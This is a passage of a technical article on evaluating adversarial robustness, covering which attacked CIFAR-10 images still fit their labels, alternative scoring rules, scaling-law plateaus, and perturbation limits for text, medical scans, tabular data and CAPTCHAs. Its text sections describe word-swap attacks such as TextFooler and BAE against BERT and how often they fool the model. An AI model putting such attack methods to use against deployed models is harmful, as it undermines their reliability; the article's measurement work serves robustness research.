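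The often-quoted estimate that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their label is higher than both of these counts because it comes from people's average error. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would name all 7,371 remaining images correctly. Adding the roughly 1,675 attacked images that the average person got right gives a human accuracy of 90.46%, or an error of about 10%, while the invalid images make up only 7.3% of the test set.

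### Five ways to score the same model

The team's correction removes the 727 invalid images from the test set. The model is then right on 7,371 of 9,273 images, or 79.49%.

The same correction that raises the model's score also raises the human estimate, from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between the model and people grows slightly, from 16.8 to 17.0 percentage points.

Removing the invalid images is only one option. In the table below, the first two scores come from Bartoldson and colleagues, and the other three are new calculations based on their counts.

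| Treatment of the 727 invalid images | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as the model's failures | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Leave them all out | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Credit the model on deceptive images, count ambiguous ones as failures | 7,655 / 10,000 | 76.55% |
| Credit the model on deceptive images, leave ambiguous ones out | 7,655 / 9,557 | 80.10% |
| Count them all as failures of the attack | 8,098 / 10,000 | 80.98% |

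The standard score of 73.71% measures how often the model keeps the original label, regardless of what the attacked image now shows. The 79.49% score measures the same thing, but only on test images that still had a readable label after this attack.

The two scores that give credit for deceptive images measure how often the model's answer fits what people see in the attacked image, so they are closer to exact-in-the-ball risk. The 76.55% score still gives credit for an ambiguous image only if the model labels it correctly, which people could not do either, so 80.10% is the fairer score.

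Under the last rule, an attack succeeds only if it fools the model with a valid image. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a benchmark for AI models that make decisions from text or images. The rule gives the highest score because it counts the model as robust on all 727 images.

That is probably too generous. If an attack at 8/255 makes people see a dog instead of a horse, the model may already classify the image as a dog at 4/255, while people still see a horse. That is an ordinary failure within the budget. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that changing people's answers usually takes a larger perturbation than changing a robust network's, so many of the 727 images may have a failure of this kind at a smaller perturbation.

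If every image whose label changed also has a label-preserving perturbation within the budget that fools the model, the model's robust accuracy against label-preserving perturbations is 73.71% and needs no correction. If none do, it is 80.98%. A tester could narrow this range by shrinking each perturbation until it only just fools the model, then asking people to label the result. If they still give the original label, the failure counts. Bartoldson and colleagues report no such test.

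Another problem with crediting deceptive images is that the model earns credit on every one, because an image counts as deceptive only if the model agrees with most of the people. If the people agreed on "dog" but the model answered "cat", the image would not count as deceptive, so it would be left out of the 80.10% instead of being counted as an error. A fairer procedure would settle each image's label from people's answers alone before looking at the model's answer.

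Agreement on 284 images selected in this way is also poor evidence that the model classifies images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this on images chosen without looking at people's answers. It used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, and 60 people chose between the two models' answers. The four models matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be close to 50%, because exactly one of the two models agrees with any given person on each picture.

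On difficult pictures, 17 other robust models matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average. This is better than chance but clearly below the 81.3% rate at which people matched one another.

### Errors in the count of invalid images

All the corrected scores depend on the count of 727, which came from three people and GPT-4. The people were colleagues who knew the classes well, but they also knew what the study was about, and the labelling page showed running totals of their accuracy and their agreement with the network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of labellers and published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add to the estimate.

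The validity rule is lenient. If one person confidently answers "horse" while the other two and GPT-4 answer "dog", the image counts as a valid horse. An image on which the four labellers split evenly also counts as valid. Fewer images would have counted as valid under a majority rule, or under the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required on MNIST.

GPT-4's weak performance biases the count in the opposite direction. Its accuracy was 20 points lower than the average person's, so a fourth person in its place would probably have kept some images from being counted as changed. A different prompt, which warned GPT-4 that some images might have been attacked, improved its accuracy by about 5% in a preliminary test.

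Some of the images may also have been unclear before the attack. The three people labeled the originals correctly 85% or 89% of the time, depending on whether the reported 25% drop is relative or in percentage points. Their errors on the originals are therefore equivalent to 3 to 4 of the 9.5 percentage points of human error that the team attributes to invalid attacked images.

Nearly a quarter of the 2,629 "attacked" images may be identical to the originals. AutoAttack normally skips any image that the model already misclassifies. In an example in the RobustBench documentation by Croce and colleagues, the model classifies 46 of 50 images correctly, and the first attack runs on only those 46. The CIFAR-10 model in the human study misclassified 632 unmodified test images, so if the team ran AutoAttack in the normal way, those 632 were never altered.

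Images that people cannot name before any attack are poor test images, so there is good reason to leave them out. But they are evidence of a problem with the dataset, not with a budget of 8/255. The team collected people's answers to the original images, but the validity rule does not use them. To estimate how many labels the attack changed, the tester should first set aside the images that people misnamed before the attack.

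A tester can also correct for labellers' mistakes by mixing in images whose true status is known. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which looks for wrong labels in image benchmarks, does this with the formula

p = (p_obs − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c)

p_obs is the share of all labels that the annotator judged wrong, f_w is the share of correct labels the annotator rejected, and f_c is the share of wrong labels the annotator accepted. The single annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones.

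The same formula shows how much the CIFAR-10 correction depends on the labellers' error rates. The labellers judged 727 of 2,629 images invalid, or 27.7%. If they had missed invalid images as often as that annotator missed wrong labels, the true share would be 38.9% and the corrected score would be 82.1% instead of 79.49%. If they had instead missed no invalid images but rejected 5% of valid ones, the true share would be 23.8% and the corrected score 78.6%. These error rates are illustrative, because nobody measured them for the CIFAR-10 labellers.

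### The images that nobody labelled

Nobody labelled the 7,371 images on which the attack failed. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would label them all correctly, so they describe their human estimates as upper bounds. Each 1% of these images that people mislabelled would lower the 90.46% estimate by about 0.7 points. The assumption is optimistic because people mislabel some CIFAR-10 photographs even without an attack, although the 7,371 images may be easier than average.

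People saw images from an attack designed to fool the network, so the 90.46% also doesn't measure people's own robustness. The team notes that an attack aimed at people might have lowered their accuracy further.

The unlabelled images could also hide invariance errors. If the attack turned a picture of a cat into something people would call a dog, and the model still answered "cat", the model gained a point under all five scoring rules. Labelling the 7,371 final images would reveal some of these errors but not all, because AutoAttack does not search for changes that matter to people after it fails to change the model's answer. Finding the rest would require a separate search, like the one Tramèr and colleagues did on MNIST.

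The correction therefore removes unfair failures but not unfair successes, so every corrected score in the table is at least as high as the standard one. A model that is too invariant would benefit most, because it would have more unfair successes left uncorrected.

### The plateau in the scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted how far robust accuracy could rise with larger models and more data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the test loss L with the formula

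L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Both B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. With perfectly realistic images, E is 0.48.

A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

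At a loss of 0.48, this gives 89.8%. With images from one of the best generators used, E is 0.56 and the plateau is about 84%. Even with unlimited data, reaching human performance by scaling alone would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

The predicted 89.8% is very close to the human estimate of 90.46%, which the team takes as a sign that invalid images cause the plateau. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a more flexible version of their formula predicts 86.8% (E = 0.52). The team also fitted the formula to accuracies under a PGD attack, which are about one point higher than under AutoAttack. None of their models scored above 74% under AutoAttack, so the prediction extends far beyond the data. The human estimate also has errors, from the unlabelled images and from pictures that were unclear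 to begin with.

The predicted plateau also applies only to one training method and one family of networks. Images with different labels in the CIFAR-10 test set are far enough apart that no theorem rules out a standard score of 100% at 8/255, although Bartoldson and colleagues write that perfect robustness is impossible. A model could exceed the plateau by answering "horse" for every image near a horse image, including those that people see as dogs.

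The 284 deceptive images alone would limit the standard score of a model that always agrees with people to about 97%. If the model also failed on all the ambiguous images, its score would be at most about 93%. The true limit could be lower, because attacks on a more human-like model would have to rely more on changes that people notice.

### Applying the correction to another model

Testing every model on only the 9,273 valid images favours the original model, because it failed on all the removed images. Suppose a second model also scores 73.71% on the full test set but withstands AutoAttack on 400 of the 727 removed images. On the filtered set, it succeeds on 6,971 of the 9,273 images, or 75.2%, while the original model scores 79.49%. The filter alone creates this gap of more than four points.

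The filter also misses invalid images that an attack on the second model would create. AutoAttack uses the gradients of the model it attacks, so it may make a horse look like a dog when attacking one model and only add texture to the horse's coat when attacking another. A list of test images cannot record which attacked images are valid, because that depends on the perturbation.

It would be fairer to repeat the labelling for each model, with the same rule and comparable labellers, and a sample of the images would be enough. If people labelled a random 300 of the 2,629 images and found the same share of invalid ones, sampling error would give the corrected score a 95% confidence interval of about 78.4% to 80.6%. Comparing two models whose corrected scores are less than about three points apart would require a larger sample.

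### Scores since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated the CIFAR-10 labelling study. The model it tested still ranked first in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 track at 8/255 in April 2026, with 73.71% robust accuracy. No entry in that track was published after 2024, and Bunzel found the same in July 2026.

Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is its accuracy under AutoAttack alone. The model is the same network with MeanSparse, an added component that suppresses small variations in the network's internal activations. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced. An attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smoother approximation when computing gradients reduced the model's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the component, reports 78.21% for the same design against a 50-step PGD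 attack. The choice of attack therefore changed this model's score by five points, nearly as much as removing the invalid images changed the original network's score.

One later model did better but is missing from the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Its accuracy was 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unmodified images. A smaller version trained for 2,000 epochs scored 71.31% under AutoAttack. A larger network trained for the same number of epochs scored 72.17%, and training it for 10,000 epochs raised the score to 74.97%.

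This score is 1.3 points above the leaderboard's best and about 15 points below the predicted plateau. The slow progress fits the forecast that scaling becomes very expensive, but it does not confirm where the plateau lies. The two models cannot be compared after a label correction, because people have labelled the attacked images for only one of them.

### Label checks by AI models

Lan and colleagues include a label check in their benchmark. Two outside AI models answer each altered task without seeing the reference answer, and an attack counts as successful only if both answers match it. On a set of text tasks, this check lowered the attacks' success rate against the model they were built on from 69.7% to 36.6%.

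The check also moved a model called Bosun from first to last in robustness among the five other models that faced the same text attacks. Before the check, the attacks fooled Bosun on 38.9% of tasks and the other four models on 45.4% to 51.9%. After the check, they fooled Bosun on 22.5% of tasks and the other four on 12.5% to 20.0%.

AI models are much cheaper than human labellers, but they may fail on the same images as the model under test. When that happens, the benchmark rejects a valid attack and overstates the model's robustness. In the CIFAR-10 study, GPT-4 misnamed 1,469 of the 2,629 attacked images. If the team had used GPT-4 as the only judge and removed all of those images, the corrected score would have been 86.4% instead of 79.49%.

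Current AI models are far more capable than GPT-4 was. Requiring two of them to agree before accepting an image does not help with this problem, because the benchmark then rejects any attack that fools either one. A tester who relies on AI models to check labels should have people label a random sample of the rejected images. If people still see the original object in many of them, the checkers are making the tested model look more robust than it is.

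## Setting limits on changes to text, medical images and tabular data

A pixel budget suits photographs because every pixel value lies on the same scale and anyone can say what the picture shows. A sentence has no such scale, since there is nothing halfway between "good" and "bad". Neither does a row in a bank's database, which mixes ages, sums of money and job types. Medical scans have pixels, but most people cannot interpret the scans. For these data, a tester still has to keep ε below the smallest distance that changes the label, but needs a different distance measure, a different oracle or both.

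### The usual limits on text

Attacks on text classifiers replace, misspell, insert or delete words. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts are never indistinguishable, so an attacker cannot aim for an invisible change. Attacks usually limit one or more of these quantities instead:

- The share of words replaced.
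- The edit distance, which is the number of single characters that the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces.
- Word similarity. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists u and v is u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Many attacks use an embedding designed to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
- Sentence similarity, which is the same calculation with one list of numbers for each whole text.

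The first two limits resemble the ℓ0 norm and have the same weakness. Morris and colleagues change "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "a winter's day", which changes one word out of eight, or four characters.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to edit film reviews so that a negative review became positive or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 to 8 out of 10, changing two words in fifteen, or 13%. Another changed the description of a film's world from "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic".

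Each edit that reverses the correct label puts an upper limit on ε*(x), measured in words. But a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the label, so a word limit low enough to exclude all reversals would also exclude most harmless rewording.

The edited reviews also show invariance errors. A small neural network trained on ordinary reviews correctly classified 79.3% of the originals but only 55.7% of the edited versions, where guessing would give 50%. After training on both kinds, it correctly classified 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited versions. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) warns that editors may change only some of the features that matter, which limits what a model can learn from their edits.

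A change that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but can change its label. In sentiment analysis, replacing a word often changes the meaning but not the label, because words such as "riveting" and "charming" mean different things but are both praise.

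### What readers make of altered text

Some attack papers include their own human checks. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that workers classified altered film reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. Researchers who tested other people's attacks got less favourable results.

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether changes to a text preserved its meaning, and required an average of 4 ("agree"). Texts altered by TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near neighbours in an embedding, averaged 3.28, and those altered by another attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. The wording of the question matters because people may call two long reviews "similar" even when the one word that differs reverses the verdict.

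They then used human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler, with a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT, a widely used language model, fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Removing only the word-similarity limit raised the success rate to 53–87%, so this limit accounted for most of the drop.

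Looser limits had also made TextFooler look more successful than another attack, GeneticAttack. TextFooler's creators had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined single word swaps. For each of four attacks, they showed crowd workers 100 swaps with a few words of context and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. An attack usually swaps several words, so they estimated the share of attacks in which every swap is acceptable as

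p(valid) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of attacks that swap i words and q is the share of acceptable swaps. For TextFooler, q was 24%, so an attack with three swaps would be valid only 1.4% of the time. Overall, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked people about the label instead, in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. Each of 378 participants judged whether five altered and five unaltered reviews were positive or negative. The reviews had at most 50 words, and the altered ones came from nine attacks. Participants gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The table shows the four attacks that both studies covered.

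| Attack | Limits on the change | Single swaps that keep the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered reviews given the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.878 | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | Synonyms from a dictionary database, no other limit | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words | 7% | 71.1% |
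| BAE | Sentence similarity at least 0.936 | 3% | 55.4% |

The attacks rank in the same order in both studies. BAE has the strictest limit on sentence similarity but the worst results in both, so a high similarity score does little to keep the label correct. BAE and BERT-Attack use a language model to find words that fit the context, so they can replace "wonderful" with "terrible", which fits most of the same places but reverses the sentiment.

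The studies differ greatly on how bad the attacks are. Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning, but people gave 85.9% of the reviews it altered their original label, which is not significantly below the rate for unaltered reviews. The second figure is the relevant one for testing sentiment classifiers, because such a test only requires the label to stay the same. By that standard, most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews seem to be real model failures.

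Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasize that people misclassified 28% of the altered reviews. But people also misclassified 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. BAE's 55.4% is close to the 50% that guessing would give, and participants had no "cannot tell" option, so many of its reviews may have been unclear instead of reversed. The study collected about 1,900 labels for a pool of roughly 3,200 altered reviews, which is enough to estimate an average but not to give each review a majority label.

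Dyrmishi and colleagues tested attacks that replaced up to 40% of a text's words and found no correlation between the number of words changed and whether people kept the original label, so a stricter limit on the share of words would not have helped preserve the label. One likely reason is that attacks such as TextFooler start with the words that most affect the classifier's output, which are often the words readers rely on most.

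### Filtering a benchmark with annotators

Benchmark designers can also remove altered texts whose label has changed. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) generated altered texts for five language tasks and discarded word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. The edit from "worst" to "wildest" would have been within this limit. Five annotators then labelled each remaining text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label.

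The paper's breakdown of the generated texts does not support its abstract's claim that around 90% of them changed the meaning or misled annotators. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts, either because too many words had changed or because the texts failed to fool other models. Of the texts that reached the annotators, 30% to 40% failed because annotators did not agree and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. Changed labels therefore account for roughly 4% to 12% of the generated texts.

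Annotators agreed most about the labels of misspelled text. On the sentiment task, their agreement before filtering was 0.50 for a typo attack and 0.20 for TextFooler, which replaces words, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reader can mentally correct "fo01ish" but cannot recover a replaced word.

A tester can filter strictly and still have attacks to use. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people can write many word swaps that preserve the meaning and still fool a model, although these swaps sounded no more natural and kept the sentiment no better than those from the best algorithms.

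### Recent checks on language-model inputs

Automatic scores and readers' judgements still differ. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on automatic measures, but when people checked a sample of the altered texts, they found that only 7% kept their meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper attributes this to removed words and to replacements that fit the context but changed the meaning, such as antonyms. Attacks on robust image classifiers are more likely to change what people see. This sample can't show whether the same is true for text, because 96% of it came from attacks on an adversarially trained model, leaving too few attacks on other models for a comparison.

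Many tests of large language models apply fixed rules instead, such as adding typos or rewording a question. *Brittlebench* (2026) accepts a change if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to answer it. To check this, a language model judged 100 samples for each combination of benchmark and type of change. For the riskiest types, such as deleting common words or merging words, three experts also labelled 35 samples per combination. The results supported the assumption that the changes mostly affect the surface of the text. But even if all 35 samples had kept their answer, the true share of changed answers could have been as high as 8%.

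*perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 such changes and measures how well each preserves meaning. Each change follows a fixed rule that does not depend on the model under test, so checking each type separately is practical. An attack that searches for a model's mistakes needs a new check for every model, as it does for images.

### Medical images and the choice of oracle

Most people can recognize a frog in a photograph, but few can tell whether a tissue sample contains cancer. The label of a medical image may come from a specialist's reading or from a laboratory test on the patient, and these two sources lead to different perturbation budgets.

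To find out whether an altered scan still contains any evidence of cancer, the tester has to ask specialists what it shows and let them answer "cannot tell". A biopsy can show that the patient has cancer, but not whether the evidence is still visible in the altered scan. If the label means "this patient has cancer", no edit to the scan can change it, so even a budget that turned the whole scan grey would count as safe.

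Specialists may also miss something real. A scan could contain a pattern that predicts the biopsy result although no specialist can see it. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, looked for such patterns in five datasets. They perturbed training images by up to 4/255 so that a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then trained a new network with those classes as the labels. On unmodified test images with their correct labels, the new network scored 59.2% on tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. (All scores here are averages over the classes, so that rare classes count equally.)

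They conclude that the network learned useful patterns that people cannot interpret. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a specialist would see the perturbed images as unchanged, but they do not report asking a specialist. If the perturbations had added visible signs of the new class, the network could have learned from those instead.

If the invisible patterns are real, adversarial training has a drawback that a specialist would not notice. Training at 4/255 lowered the score on unmodified tissue samples from 88.6% to 76.1%. The network has learned to ignore changes that do not matter when a specialist is the oracle, but if the oracle is a laboratory test, it may have discarded information about the patient. However, the patterns were fragile. On tissue images altered by blurring, noise, compression and similar changes, the ordinary network's score fell to 24.9%, while the adversarially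 trained one scored 45.8%.

Mouton and colleagues repeated the training at 8/255. The adversarially trained networks did slightly worse on unmodified images than those trained at 4/255, but the overall trends were the same, so their main conclusions do not depend on which of the two budgets they used. The comparison cannot show which budget preserves the label, because nobody relabelled the images.

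The safe budget probably varies between medical tasks. An ℓ∞ attack can erase a brightness difference of up to twice its budget, so a budget of 4/255 can remove a difference of about 3% of the full range, and a budget of 8/255 can remove about 6%. A kidney on a CT scan would probably remain visible at either budget, but a faint shadow on a lung might not. A study of medical images would also need images larger than the 32 × 32 pixels used here, because specialists might be unable to read even unaltered images at that size.

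### Choosing ε from a target success rate

In tabular data, each input is a row of facts, and the label is often a recorded event, such as whether a customer repaid a loan. If an attacker alters the row, it no longer matches any customer, so there is no event to look up. Asking people does not help much, because nobody can tell from a row of numbers whether a loan was repaid.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, write that earlier researchers chose perturbation sizes for such data arbitrarily. Their replacement uses a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote. They define the attack's success rate at a budget ε as

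η(ε) = 1 − (robust accuracy at ε) / (clean accuracy)

and look for the ε at which η is 10%. If the forest classifies 80% of the unmodified rows correctly, for example, they want the budget at which 72% survive. The algorithm trains an ordinary forest, guesses a budget and uses an exact solver to find which test rows an attacker could change successfully. It then adjusts the guess and repeats until the success rate is close to 10%.

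The table shows the budgets they chose, followed by the median results for ordinary random forests in their later experiments, where they retuned the forests' settings. The last column is calculated from those medians.

| Dataset | Chosen ε (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.0033 | 85% | 84% | 1% |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73% | 70% | 4% |
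| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.04 | 92% | 83% | 10% |
| Wine | 0.05 | 97% | 86% | 11% |
| Malware prediction | 0.007 | 58% | 41% | 29% |
| Payment fraud | 0.00015 | 77% | 10% | 87% |

This method is more practical than a guess because it helps avoid budgets at which every model scores 0% or none loses any accuracy. Such budgets cannot separate good defences from bad ones. But the method sets the difficulty of the test for one forest and doesn't check the label, so the chosen budget depends on d(x), the smallest change that fools the model, and not on ε*(x).

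Two of their results show the difference. On the larger or more complex datasets, deeper trees led to smaller budgets, although the depth of a decision tree does not affect the correct label of a loan application. The last column of the table also shows that a budget chosen for one forest can be far too easy or too hard for another. On the fraud data, the attack meant to succeed 10% of the time succeeded 87% of the time.

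The ℓ∞ norm is also poorly suited to many columns. Gerlach and colleagues converted categories such as job types into numbers, which arbitrarily places some categories closer together than others. A small change to such a number can also produce a value between two categories that represents no category.

### Limits from domain rules

In some domains, rules can identify impossible inputs without human judgment. For example, computers send data over a network using protocols such as TCP and UDP, but only TCP traffic has TCP flags, which are markers that control a connection. A record of UDP traffic with a TCP flag set cannot be genuine, however small the change that produced it.

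In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned such rules from network traffic and phishing data. Their algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes any rule that a real example breaks. For example, if each record has two yes-or-no features and the data contain only "yes, yes" and "no, no", the remaining rules require the two features to be equal. A second algorithm then adjusts each attacked record until it satisfies the rules or exceeds the budget.

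Up to 82% of the records from standard attacks broke the learned rules. Enforcing the rules raised the model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%. A test with only a norm budget would therefore have counted many records as model failures even though they could never occur and a simple filter could reject them.

Learned rules can be too strict. If the training data lack a rare but legitimate kind of traffic, the algorithm may forbid it. In the extreme case, the rules allow only records in the training data. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore look for the most permissive rules they can learn, which give the attacker the most freedom.

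Domain rules mainly exclude inputs that have no label, and they do not guarantee that a valid input keeps its original label. An attacker could edit a record of malicious traffic until it satisfied every rule and was classified as harmless, but the traffic it describes might no longer do any damage. To find out, the tester would have to send that traffic to a test machine, much as a virtual machine can be used to check whether an altered PDF file is still malicious.

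### CAPTCHAs that people can still read

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from programs, for example by asking what a picture shows. Here the website's designer is the attacker and perturbs the picture so that a program misreads it. If people misread it too, the CAPTCHA fails, so the purpose of limiting the perturbation is to preserve the label people give the picture.

Litman and Hajaj (2026), in *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, show that the noise needed to make a network misclassify a picture depends heavily on the target class. Their baseline method needed a noise setting of 0.145 and 175 steps to make a network label a Shetland sheepdog as a sea lion, but only 0.025 and 76 steps to make it label the dog as a hognose snake. This setting controls the strength of each step, so it is not comparable to a budget on the total change. They therefore choose a wrong class to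 which the network already assigns a fairly high probability. They also concentrate the noise on the pixels that affect the answer most, which often reduced its ℓ2 size by 20% to 40%.

Less noise probably improves readability, but Litman and Hajaj infer readability from the size of the distortion and report no test with users. Two changes of equal ℓ2 size can affect people very differently, as with the goldfinch and the pineapple. Choosing a plausible wrong class could even work against the designer if people also confuse the two classes, as they might with similar dog breeds.

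A CAPTCHA works only if the change that fools the program is smaller than the change that misleads people. That margin may shrink as programs improve. Litman and Hajaj repeatedly retrained a network on perturbed pictures. The average number of steps needed to make it pick a randomly selected wrong class rose from 43 to 62, but the average stayed between 21 and 25 when they chose the wrong class. A designer can measure the margin by recording how often real users answer correctly, and reduce the noise when too many fail.
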